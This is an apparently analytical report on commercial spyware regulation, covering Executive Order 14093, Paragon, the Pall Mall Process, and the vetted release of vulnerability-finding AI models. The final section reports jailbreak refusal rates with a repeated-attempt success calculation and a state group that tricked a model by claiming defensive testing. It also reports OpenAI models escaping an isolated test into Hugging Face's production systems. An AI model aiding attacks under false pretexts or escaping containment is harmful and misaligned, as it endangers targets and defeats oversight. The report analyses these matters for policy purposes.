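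Even this limited role would make restraints on the vendor more useful. Unlike the buyer of a standalone exploit, a Pegasus customer who depends on NSO's servers cannot simply keep using the software if NSO closes. NSO could also cut off a customer that abused the system. WhatsApp's injunction excludes governments, but it would still bind NSO when the firm delivered spyware for one.

### Executive Order 14093 and Paragon

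Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware if they determine that it poses a significant counterintelligence or security risk to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments or people. The first kind of risk arises, for example, if the vendor passes on data without permission or is controlled by a foreign government that spies on the United States. The second includes surveillance of journalists and dissidents. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor knew about the risk and did something about it, such as cancelling a contract.

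The order gives vendors a reason to choose their customers carefully, because one sale to a repressive government can cost them the American market. It doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular sale broke the law. But it has several gaps:

- Each agency judges for itself whether a product is too risky.
- An agency head can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.
- The order defines commercial spyware as an end-to-end software suite, so it does not cover an agency that buys a separate exploit and builds the rest.
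- It does not bind state or local police.

Any president can also revoke the order. It was still in force in late 2025, but the Paragon case suggests that its effect depends heavily on who applies it.

Paragon, an Israeli firm founded in 2019, presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO. It said it sold only to democracies, and its contracts prohibited the use of its spyware, Graphite, against journalists and activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that it had stopped a Graphite campaign against about 90 users, including journalists. The people WhatsApp warned included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, who helped found an organisation that rescues migrants at sea.

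Paragon then ended its contracts with the Italian government. In June 2025, an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite on Casarini and a colleague, and judged that they had proper authorisation. It found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. A week later, Citizen Lab reported that Graphite had infected the phones of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and a prominent European journalist who remained anonymous. It linked both attacks to the same customer, which it did not identify.

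Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, reports that European victims of all three spyware products face years of legal battles and get few answers because governments treat the surveillance as a national security matter. Selling only to democracies can protect a vendor's reputation more than it protects journalists, who may be little more likely to find out who hacked them than if the buyer were not a democracy.

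Paragon still penalized its customer by ending the Italian contracts, which was more than Netragard could do once Hacking Team had its exploits. The American order encourages this kind of response. However, Paragon acted only after WhatsApp had exposed the campaign, so its own checks had either missed the problem or failed to stop it.

The US immigration enforcement agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration suspended the contract within weeks to check that it complied with the order, and the Trump administration let it go ahead at the end of August 2025, after the Italian findings had become public. The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners had bought Paragon in December 2024, which would have reduced any worry about foreign control but not about misuse. The government gave no public explanation at the time, so outsiders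 could not tell how it had weighed the Italian cases.

### Vendors that move between countries

Listing companies one by one is slow. In September 2026, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company, according to Techdirt's *entity list*. The request came almost three years after Reuters published its investigation of Appin.

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* project tries to map everyone a regulator might have to track. Its researchers started with known spyware vendors and used public sources such as company registers to trace the people and firms connected to them. The first edition, in 2024, covered 435 entities in 42 countries: 49 vendors, 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. A 2025 update raised the total to 561 entities in 46 countries.

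Fewer than one in eight entities in the dataset's first edition was a spyware vendor, so the total of more than 500 entities is not a count of spyware firms. The increase between editions may reflect better research as well as a growing trade, and the dataset omits vendors that leave no public trace. It is more useful for showing how companies are connected than for measuring how much they sell.

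The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) finds that vendors set up subsidiaries across borders to avoid restrictions in any single country. It gives the example of QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that established a subsidiary abroad to reach the European market when export controls restricted it. QuaDream sold its spyware through InReach, a company in Cyprus. Cyprus is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but has to apply the EU's own export rules.

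QuaDream reportedly closed in April 2023 despite the move, days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft published research on its spyware. The move still shows why an Israeli licence requirement and an American blacklist have different weaknesses. Israel controls exports from Israel, so a vendor can try to sell from another country. The American blacklist applies wherever the named company operates, but a new company under a new name can avoid it until someone connects the two companies.

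The Atlantic Council also found that founders and staff often reappear at new firms after their old ones attract attention or stop making money. It recommends that regulators target the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and follow individuals from one firm to the next. (It expects the same problem with Chinese companies that buy access to American AI models through subsidiaries.) The Intellexa sanctions were a step in that direction, but their partial reversal shows that following people takes continued political will.

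### One firm's losses and the size of the market

The listing clearly hurt NSO, but that does little for victims if customers can switch to another vendor. NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, said in an August 2024 deposition reported by Courthouse News that several competitors had developed capabilities similar to NSO's since WhatsApp sued in 2019. NSO had an interest in making its conduct look ordinary, but his statement fits the market, where customers could choose Predator or Graphite and Pegasus was still available.

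In Google's yearly count of zero-days, spyware firms and their customers overtook state espionage groups in 2025, four years after NSO's listing and a year after the Treasury's sanctions on Intellexa. This also suggests that those measures have not greatly reduced the supply of spyware.

The count of zero-days is still a poor measure of abuse. It misses undetected attacks, and Google could not attribute about half of the zero-days it tracked. One zero-day may serve a single operation or hundreds, and a customer can infect many phones with flaws that Apple or Google has already fixed. A firm under pressure might use up more zero-days, because defenders who are watching it closely keep patching the ones it has. So the figures give good reason to doubt that the market collapsed, but they can't show whether it is smaller than it would have been without the sanctions.

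Supporters of sanctions can reply that a measure may be worthwhile even if rivals take over some of the business. A new entrant has to recruit engineers, find exploits and win the trust of governments, and in the meantime some customers go without spyware or use a worse product. Investors also have to consider what happened to NSO, and the prices of the two big Israeli firms suggest that they do. Simonds's group agreed to pay tens of millions of dollars for NSO, while AE Industrial reportedly paid at least $500 million for Paragon less than a year earlier. NSO's debts and lawsuits explain part of the difference, and Paragon may have had better prospects anyway, but a founder deciding which customers to accept would still notice a gap that large.

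The deterrent may have been strongest for firms that wanted American customers or investors. Paragon wanted both, and it built its business around a promise of restraint. Intellexa had less to gain from Washington's approval and continued to operate under sanctions. This is a reason to keep penalties in place until a firm's conduct changes, since a firm that expects them to end anyway has little incentive to reform. Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton made a similar point after WhatsApp's new accusations against NSO, remarking that the company was "doing an amazing job" of arguing that it should stay sanctioned (The Citizen Lab, *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting*, 2026).

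The evidence for deterrence is therefore reasonable but indirect, and it is more about costs to spyware firms than about their victims. Israel's shorter list of permitted customers is probably the best sign of an effect beyond one company, because it applied to every Israeli exporter. How much it helped depended on whether the excluded governments could buy elsewhere, and some probably could.

Cheaper exploits could further weaken the deterrent. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argues that AI lowers the cost of finding and using flaws, which makes it harder for sanctions to make vendors unprofitable and lets new vendors start with less money. It still recommends keeping sanctions and listings up to date. That seems right for firms that still need large investors and American suppliers, but a small vendor that can find its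 own exploits with AI would lose much less by being listed.

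## The Pall Mall Process

Spyware firms usually face sanctions and lawsuits only after somebody has exposed them. In February 2024, Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to agree in advance on how governments and companies in the trade should behave. It has produced a declaration, a code of practice for states (April 2025) and guidelines for companies (November 2026). All three are voluntary, so the process is a good test of how much governments can change this market through promises alone.

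### Who takes part

The Pall Mall Process started on 6 February 2024, when governments, companies, academics and campaigners met at Lancaster House in London. Their declaration, available in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), called for international action and acknowledged that hacking tools have legitimate uses. Twenty-five states and two international organisations endorsed it. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, has both defended and criticised the process. Her *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2025) calls the document no more than a declaration of intent.

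The second conference, in Paris in April 2025, drew 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). Twenty-one countries signed the Code of Practice for States at the end. The United States attended without signing but joined within weeks, and the total has since reached 27. Many of the same countries had already joined an American-led agreement on spyware in 2023. CyberScoop reported that this agreement had 23 signatories by early 2025.

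Some of the Code's backers have poor records on spyware. Paulus lists Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland as countries whose governments have abused it, and Austria, Germany, Hungary, Ireland and Luxembourg as countries where spyware vendors are or were based. Signatures from these countries are more useful than those from countries with no part in the trade, if these countries change something as a result.

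The missing countries are a bigger problem. Panagiotopoulos reported that Israel, India and Spain were still outside the process in mid-2026. Neither Cyprus nor the United Arab Emirates was among the Code's first 25 backers. NSO Group gets its export licences from Israel, Appin sold hacking for hire from India, and Crowdfense buys exploits from Dubai. Many buyers are missing too. If British intelligence is right that about 100 countries have bought such tools, the Code's backers make up at most just over a quarter of them.

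### What governments promised in 2025

The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) groups its commitments under four pillars. Accountability covers the rules for the trade and the penalties for breaking them. Precision means confining hacking tools to lawful and necessary purposes. Oversight means that a court, a parliament or another independent body reviews how the government uses these tools. Transparency mostly means that governments and companies should know who their suppliers are and tell the public something about them.

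The Code depends on the phrase "irresponsible use", which it defines as use that threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace "without appropriate safeguards and oversight in place", or use that is inconsistent with international law or with the UN's framework for how states should behave online. The definition applies "with due regard to domestic law where relevant". Paulus points out that it does not settle whether a practice is irresponsible if it is legal at home but violates internationally recognised human rights, which is the usual situation in spyware scandals. Italy's parliamentary committee, for example, found that the intelligence services had proper authorisation to spy on a founder of a migrant rescue group. Under the Code's definition, the Italian government could call that surveillance responsible and its critics could call it irresponsible.

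A state can regulate the trade, buy from it and use what it buys. The Code has commitments for all three roles, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Role of the state | A promise that outsiders could check | A promise that they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Limiting each export to "a specific end-user" and a defined lawful purpose | "Exploring opportunities to update" export controls |
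| Customer | Defining "which entities under their jurisdiction are authorised" to buy and hold such tools | "Exploring opportunities" to shut irresponsible vendors out of government contracts |
| User | Having a court or an "alternative competent authority" review government use | Ensuring that government use "does not violate human rights and fundamental freedoms" |

The promise about end users is probably the most valuable for regulators. A government that kept it could not issue a blanket licence like the one that let Hacking Team sell in 46 countries. But outsiders need to see the licences to check whether governments keep the promise, and states promised only to explore "appropriate transparency" about export decisions. States also agreed to consider the risk of internal repression when deciding on licences. EU law already had a similar test for surveillance products, so this added little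 for the 17 EU members among the first 25 backers.

As customers, states agreed to assess vendors' cybersecurity and respect for human rights, but did not commit to rejecting any vendor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which represents security companies and researchers through its Hacking Policy Council, notes that the Code neither prohibits purchases of high-risk spyware nor requires a government to tell a software maker about a zero-day it buys or uses. The council did get the language it most wanted, which treats penetration testing, bug bounties and coordinated disclosure as legitimate. By contrast, Executive Order 14093 had already barred American agencies from using spyware they judged too risky.

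As users, states promised that officials would follow "a clear decision-making and authorisation process" and record it. An independent reviewer could check those records even if the public could not. The promise not to violate human rights is clear enough, but operations are secret, so outsiders normally learn of a violation only if a victim has their phone examined.

The Code also covers people who leave government with offensive skills. Peter Williams, who worked for Australian intelligence before he stole from Trenchant, is an example. States agreed to explore ways to deter misuse of these skills and controls on researchers who work under government contracts. These measures probably would not have stopped Williams, who stayed in the trusted part of the industry and broke its rules.

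Of the 47 practices in the Code, 16 commit states only to "exploring" opportunities, which a government could do by holding a meeting. Some of the others include qualifications such as "where relevant" or "as appropriate", and the whole list is subject to national law. These terms make the Code easy for a government to sign, but they also make it very hard to show that a government has broken a commitment.

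### The 2026 guidelines for companies

Representatives of 43 countries attended the third conference in November 2026. On 11 November, fourteen governments, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed guidelines for industry (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). That is about half the number that endorsed the Code for States. No spyware firm or broker had to sign anything, because governments endorsed the guidelines on the industry's behalf.

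The guidelines are for businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, lists their four headings: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers and comply with export controls. They should also control access to their tools by technical means such as encryption, keep monitoring who can use them, and have a system for reporting abuse.

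Under the guidelines, a company should stop both sales and support if there is a credible risk of serious misuse. This is their strongest request, because a Pegasus customer depends on NSO's servers and spyware without support soon stops working on updated phones. But the company itself has to decide when the risk is credible, and it loses a customer if it decides that it is. The guidelines are weaker on remedies for victims, which companies need only "consider".

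Access Now wanted mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a tool that a customer was abusing. A kill switch is practical for spyware that runs through the vendor's servers, but it would be nearly useless for a broker like Netragard, whose customer received the exploit code and could copy it. Paulus made a similar point in The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand, diplomatic Pall Mall Process hits a pivot point*, warning, "You can't slap the same rules on spyware vendors as on exploit brokers."

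At a workshop on technical safeguards at the Paris conference, JD Work of the US National Security Council called such safeguards impossible and joked that bad actors would behave better if they knew that "we'll kill them". The Record took this remark as a metaphor. His technical objection is reasonable for exploits that the customer takes away but goes too far for systems that the vendor hosts.

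Vendors that follow the guidelines and monitor who uses their tools could find it harder to claim that only the customer can see what the software does. Governments could reasonably ask these vendors what they knew. Intelligence services may resist the monitoring, though, because few of them want a foreign company tracking their operations.

There are no direct penalties for a firm that ignores the guidelines. Martin reports that any pressure will have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. A purchasing office would need to make the guidelines a condition of its contracts, or a licensing office would need to count a breach against the exporter. If the American, German and Italian governments all did this, vendors that refused to follow the guidelines would lose important customers. If none of them does, a firm that vets nobody has lower costs than one that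 vets carefully, and it can sell to more governments.

The French foreign ministry argued that "A voluntary code is not, however, an optional code", because a government that makes a promise in front of its peers has committed itself. That may be true of the 14 governments, but the companies have made no such promise.

### AI in the two documents

The Code mentions AI once, in its preface. Its supporters recognise that AI can help defenders detect and respond to attacks, but they expect it to make hacking tools more widely available and "more difficult to monitor and regulate". None of the 47 practices refers to AI, so no state has promised to act on it under the Code.

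The Code's general promises might still apply to some AI products. Paulus describes the tools it covers as able to access and manipulate a device "remotely without authorisation". A commercial AI agent sold for breaking into networks could fit that description. A general model that can write exploits is a harder case, for much the same reason that it does not fit the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software. Paulus also criticises the process for leaving out free hacking toolkits such as Metasploit and products such as Cobalt Strike, which companies use to test their own defences but attackers can use too. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably also be left out because, like Metasploit, they are free.

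Neither Martin nor Starks describes a rule on AI in the 2026 guidelines. According to Starks, AI was a main topic of the November meeting. The French ministry named AI, growing automation and new business models among the subjects for further work.

### The argument over normalisation

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, thinks the process may do harm. On this view, a set of rules for responsible spyware assumes that such spyware exists. Governments used to deny using spyware, but Ní Aoláin told Panagiotopoulos in an interview that the process "moves us from a denialism of use to an embrace of use" and described it as a framework that anticipates and encourages more of it.

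Ní Aoláin published a policy paper on the process in June 2026. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *The Human Rights Center and European Digital Rights Held a Brussels Press Conference* (2026), the paper argues that some uses of spyware may be incompatible with European states' human rights obligations, whatever the safeguards. Supporters of the Code could accept this argument, but the Code rules out discriminatory targeting and human rights violations only in general terms and does not list forbidden tools or targets.

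The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, openly calls commercial hacking tools "an essential part of many countries' toolkits" against serious crime and security threats, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. According to Martin, some participants in the process complained that Britain and France wanted to restrict other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries. The process does not cover tools that governments develop for themselves, which suits countries with large intelligence agencies.

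How much harm this does depends on what governments would have done otherwise. Many had already bought hacking tools, and few of those can have needed the Pall Mall Process to persuade them. The argument that it does harm is stronger for a government considering its first purchase. Its officials can now cite a code that calls such purchases legitimate, and they may soon be able to cite a supplier that advertises compliance with international guidelines.

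Paulus, who supports the process, raises a related worry. More customers for responsible vendors means a larger market, and if a responsible government loses an election, its successor inherits the tools, contracts and trained staff. A change of government also mattered in Poland, but in the opposite direction. Prosecutors there are now pursuing people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government, and the current one backed the Code.

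Companies can also benefit from association with the process. In late 2025 Britain and France consulted the industry and others on good practice. The UK government's notice, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*, stated that a response was neither a formal commitment to the process nor membership of it. NSO Group nevertheless cited its submission as evidence of its commitment to responsible governance. French and British officials told The Record that they had not invited NSO, and diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating countries. The officials could not stop NSO from citing its questionnaire response, and a government purchasing officer might mistake that response for a formal commitment or membership.

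The consultation received 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry. Its findings give some support to the case for common standards. Respondents thought that customer vetting, supplier checks and openness about company ownership were important, but companies practised them unevenly.

### The case for a small group

Paulus mainly defends the way the process works. Other cyber diplomacy projects gathered many states and achieved little, whereas Britain and France chose a small group of like-minded countries and a narrow problem. Russia, which can block changes to the Wassenaar lists, has no vote in the Pall Mall Process. Britain and France started the process in February 2024 and had a code 14 months later, while the Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure took four years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Wassenaar members were drafting controls to write into law,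 and promises like those in the code are easier to agree on.

Preparing the Code also made officials talk to each other. The organisers sent each government a survey about its existing practices, and foreign ministries had to ask other ministries and agencies how they handled hacking tools. Paulus says this started new debates inside governments. The benefit is modest but plausible, since a government can't control its purchases if its ministries don't know what the others are buying.

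Accounts differ on how much outsiders contributed. Paulus thinks that companies, campaigners and academics meaningfully influenced the Code for States, and the Hacking Policy Council's success supports this. Ní Aoláin describes civil society's involvement as "ad hoc and unsystematic", with groups usually brought in at the last minute. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told Starks that negotiations moved the later guidelines from a heavy emphasis on national security towards a better balance with human rights. Campaigners may therefore have had more effect on the wording than they expected, though they did not get the binding rules they wanted.

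Paulus describes a trade-off facing any voluntary code for this industry. Many companies will follow weak rules but change little, while few will sign up to demanding ones and the rest may move further out of sight. Either way, the code may have little effect on the market. The solution is to reward compliance with contracts, licences or investment, which requires government measures that are not voluntary for the companies. Paulus suggests using the industry guidelines this way, as a reference for purchasing rules, export decisions and investors' checks.

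Critics want to go straight to binding law. ARTICLE 19's *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case* (2025) argues that the EU should set red lines alongside the Code, and Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, urges states to work towards a binding and enforceable framework. Paulus partly agrees, telling Panagiotopoulos that without a way to hold states to account, the Code becomes "a mere declaration of intent that will hardly have political consequences". But Paulus thinks that governments with weaker intelligence services depend on bought tools and are unlikely to accept such a mechanism voluntarily. If so, insisting on a strict treaty now would probably keep out the customers it is most important to bind.

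### Evidence of effect

More than a year and a half after states adopted the Code, no national law, purchasing rule or refused contract can be publicly traced to it. Most of the follow-up has been help for governments that want to act. France and Britain hold quarterly workshops for the signatories and have organised events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Brockmann, 2026) explains to the Code's supporters how to use export controls on these tools. A licensing officer may well have refused a sale after reading the guide, but no such case is public.

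Evidence is lacking partly because there is little record-keeping. Pytlak told Starks that countries are taking measures at home but that "there isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism". In June 2025 Paulus had proposed a simple one. Researchers and campaigners would record what states did and which commitments they broke, governments would publish reports, and everyone would answer a standard survey so that outsiders could compare the results. Seventeen months later, Pytlak said participants still had to make implementation more concrete.

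An American decision shows how hard it is to tell whether the Code has any effect. The United States backed the Code in April 2025, and so agreed to assess whether its vendors respect human rights. Four months later it let ICE's contract with Paragon go ahead. Officials may have assessed Paragon and been satisfied, or they may never have considered the Code. The Code did not require them to disclose which.

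## Limited release of AI models that find vulnerabilities

The Pall Mall guidelines ask hacking firms to vet their customers, control access to their tools and watch for abuse. Anthropic and OpenAI do versions of all three for AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model to the public and would instead give selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

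### Why Anthropic held the model back

Glasswing started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Many of these organisations patch the software they were going to search, so Anthropic was giving a tool for finding vulnerabilities mainly to those who could also fix them.

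Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into attacks, which *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives as one of the main reasons for the model's limited release. Finding flaws was less of a worry because public models could already do that. Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, but it could hardly ever turn them into attacks.

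The clearest comparison of the two models used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the trial. The test program imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox or other extra defences, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer by themselves. Carlini and colleagues also describe a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox, but they give no success rate for such attacks.

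The searches were cheap. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If there were about 40, each cost roughly $500. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

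Exploits cost a little more. Mythos Preview wrote two that give an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, one for under $1,000 and one for under $2,000. It started from publicly known flaws and took less than a day for each exploit, while RAND found a median of 22 days for the same step.

Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. In April, contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. A larger check was less flattering. A progress report of 22 May, also published as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of them as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. If the same share held for all 6,202 findings with those ratings, the number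 of serious flaws would be

$$6{,}202 \times \frac{1{,}094}{1{,}752} \approx 3{,}870$$

This may be too high, since Anthropic's practice is to send the most severe findings to reviewers first.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by then. Outsiders cannot check most of that total, but Mozilla's figures are fairly concrete. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

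### Tests since April

In April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with weak defences. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that the version AISI tested first succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. The network had no active defences, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

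AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and AISI told them only their goal, which was to obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

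Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

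The result is still a large advance over April's. It shows that a model can find its own way into a carefully configured network when nobody is watching, but it provides little evidence about how a model would do against a network with alert staff.

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results on well-protected targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation firm Irregular, reports that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws in both cases. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for the company, and decided to release it but reserve its most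 advanced hacking abilities for approved users.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

Anthropic has moved towards a similar arrangement. Anyone may use its public models to review their own code or patch known flaws, but safeguards can block riskier work such as testing an exploit. Customers who need to do such work can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the safeguards. The programme has had three tiers since 6 October 2026, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest.

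| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team | Writing exploits and attacking systems with their owners' permission | Organisations | The same, plus evidence of testing work, background checks and controlled devices | Up to 75 |
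| Specialized | The same for critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | The same, plus an in-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team access, a testing firm can show an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although demand has slowed its answers to Red Team applications.

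Anthropic may refuse applicants for reasons that would surprise an exploit broker. An earlier version of its rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, explains that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capability. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access. A firm like Hacking Team would probably fail both tests, even though its customers were governments.

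Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug bounty work. A firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply separately for each service. Usually, the firm's staff do the work, and the client receives a finished report or patch but never gives the model instructions. This rule addresses the problem that defeated Netragard, which could not see who its customer was supplying.

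Anthropic can also monitor approved users, because the model runs on servers that the users do not control. It requires participants to let it keep data on their use so that it can detect misuse, though organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme without leaving those records. People review some of the automated warnings, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation. An exploit broker cannot monitor use or withdraw access after delivery. But withdrawing access to the model does not recover an exploit that it has already written.

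OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI judges applications on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Individuals also need hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in, so a thief cannot take over an approved account with a password alone. In mid-2026 OpenAI prohibited approved organisations from extending their access to customers or other outsiders.

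Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) wrote in *Beyond Glasswing* in June that Anthropic had restricted access to a small group, while OpenAI argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. Both companies now offer powerful models to the public and loosen the safeguards for people they have checked.

For everyone else, the restriction is only as good as the safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would succeed with a probability of

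$$1 - 0.915^5 \approx 0.36$$

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has separate filters that can stop what the model lets through. The calculation still shows why a company should look at an account's whole history, which OpenAI says it does for users it considers high-risk.

Checking customers does not prevent accidents in the developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped a test that the company thought was isolated and reached the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten its controls.

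### Espionage under false pretences

A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows what vetting and monitoring can each do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of Anthropic's general models against about 30 organisations. The group told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the detailed work, and the group broke into a small number of the targets.

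The group did not have to get through a vetting programme, because the model was on general sale. Vetting would have made the lie harder to pull off, since anyone can type a false explanation, but an application for Red Team access needs a registered company, qualified testers and consistent documents. An ordinary criminal might give up at that point. An intelligence service could probably set up a suitable company or take over an approved company's account, much as Hacking Team used an American company as its proxy. Anthropic's requirement that small firms have been registered for a year would then mostly just delay the service.

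Monitoring worked better. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 from activity on its own service, and it could describe from its records what the attackers had done. Most spyware cases, by contrast, begin when a victim finds something strange on a phone. But the attackers had already broken into some of their targets, and outsiders can't tell how many similar campaigns Anthropic has missed.

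Approved users may also be harder to monitor than the public. Repeated attempts to break into networks stand out on an ordinary account, but a penetration testing firm makes them every day, so the AI provider has to judge whether the networks' owners agreed. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest customer could falsely confirm this. Checking a sample of these approvals directly with the owners would be slow, but it would catch false confirmations that usage records can't reveal.

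### The repair backlog

Anthropic lists many of the flaws it finds in open-source software in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the programme from the start, reviewed the ledger in November and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This repair rate of about 4% is slightly below the 5 to 26% that Lbath and colleagues found for other bulk reports to outside maintainers.

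VulnCheck's review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". This comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the review, concludes that part of the criticism holds and part misreads the figures. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

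The ledger probably undercounts fixes, even for open-source software. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. Still, the recent trend is poor. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in September. Over the next eight weeks, Anthropic recorded only 15 more, while it added almost 12,000 findings.

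VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are real, and here it has a point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), reviewers had checked 5,008 findings by 26 August and 6,376 by 2 November, an increase of 1,368. Over the same period, confirmed flaws rose by 1,433, from 4,576 to 6,009. Reviewers cannot confirm more new flaws than they check, so Anthropic must have reclassified some older findings or changed how it counts. The rate may still be right, but its rise from 91.4% does not show that the model's newer findings are better.

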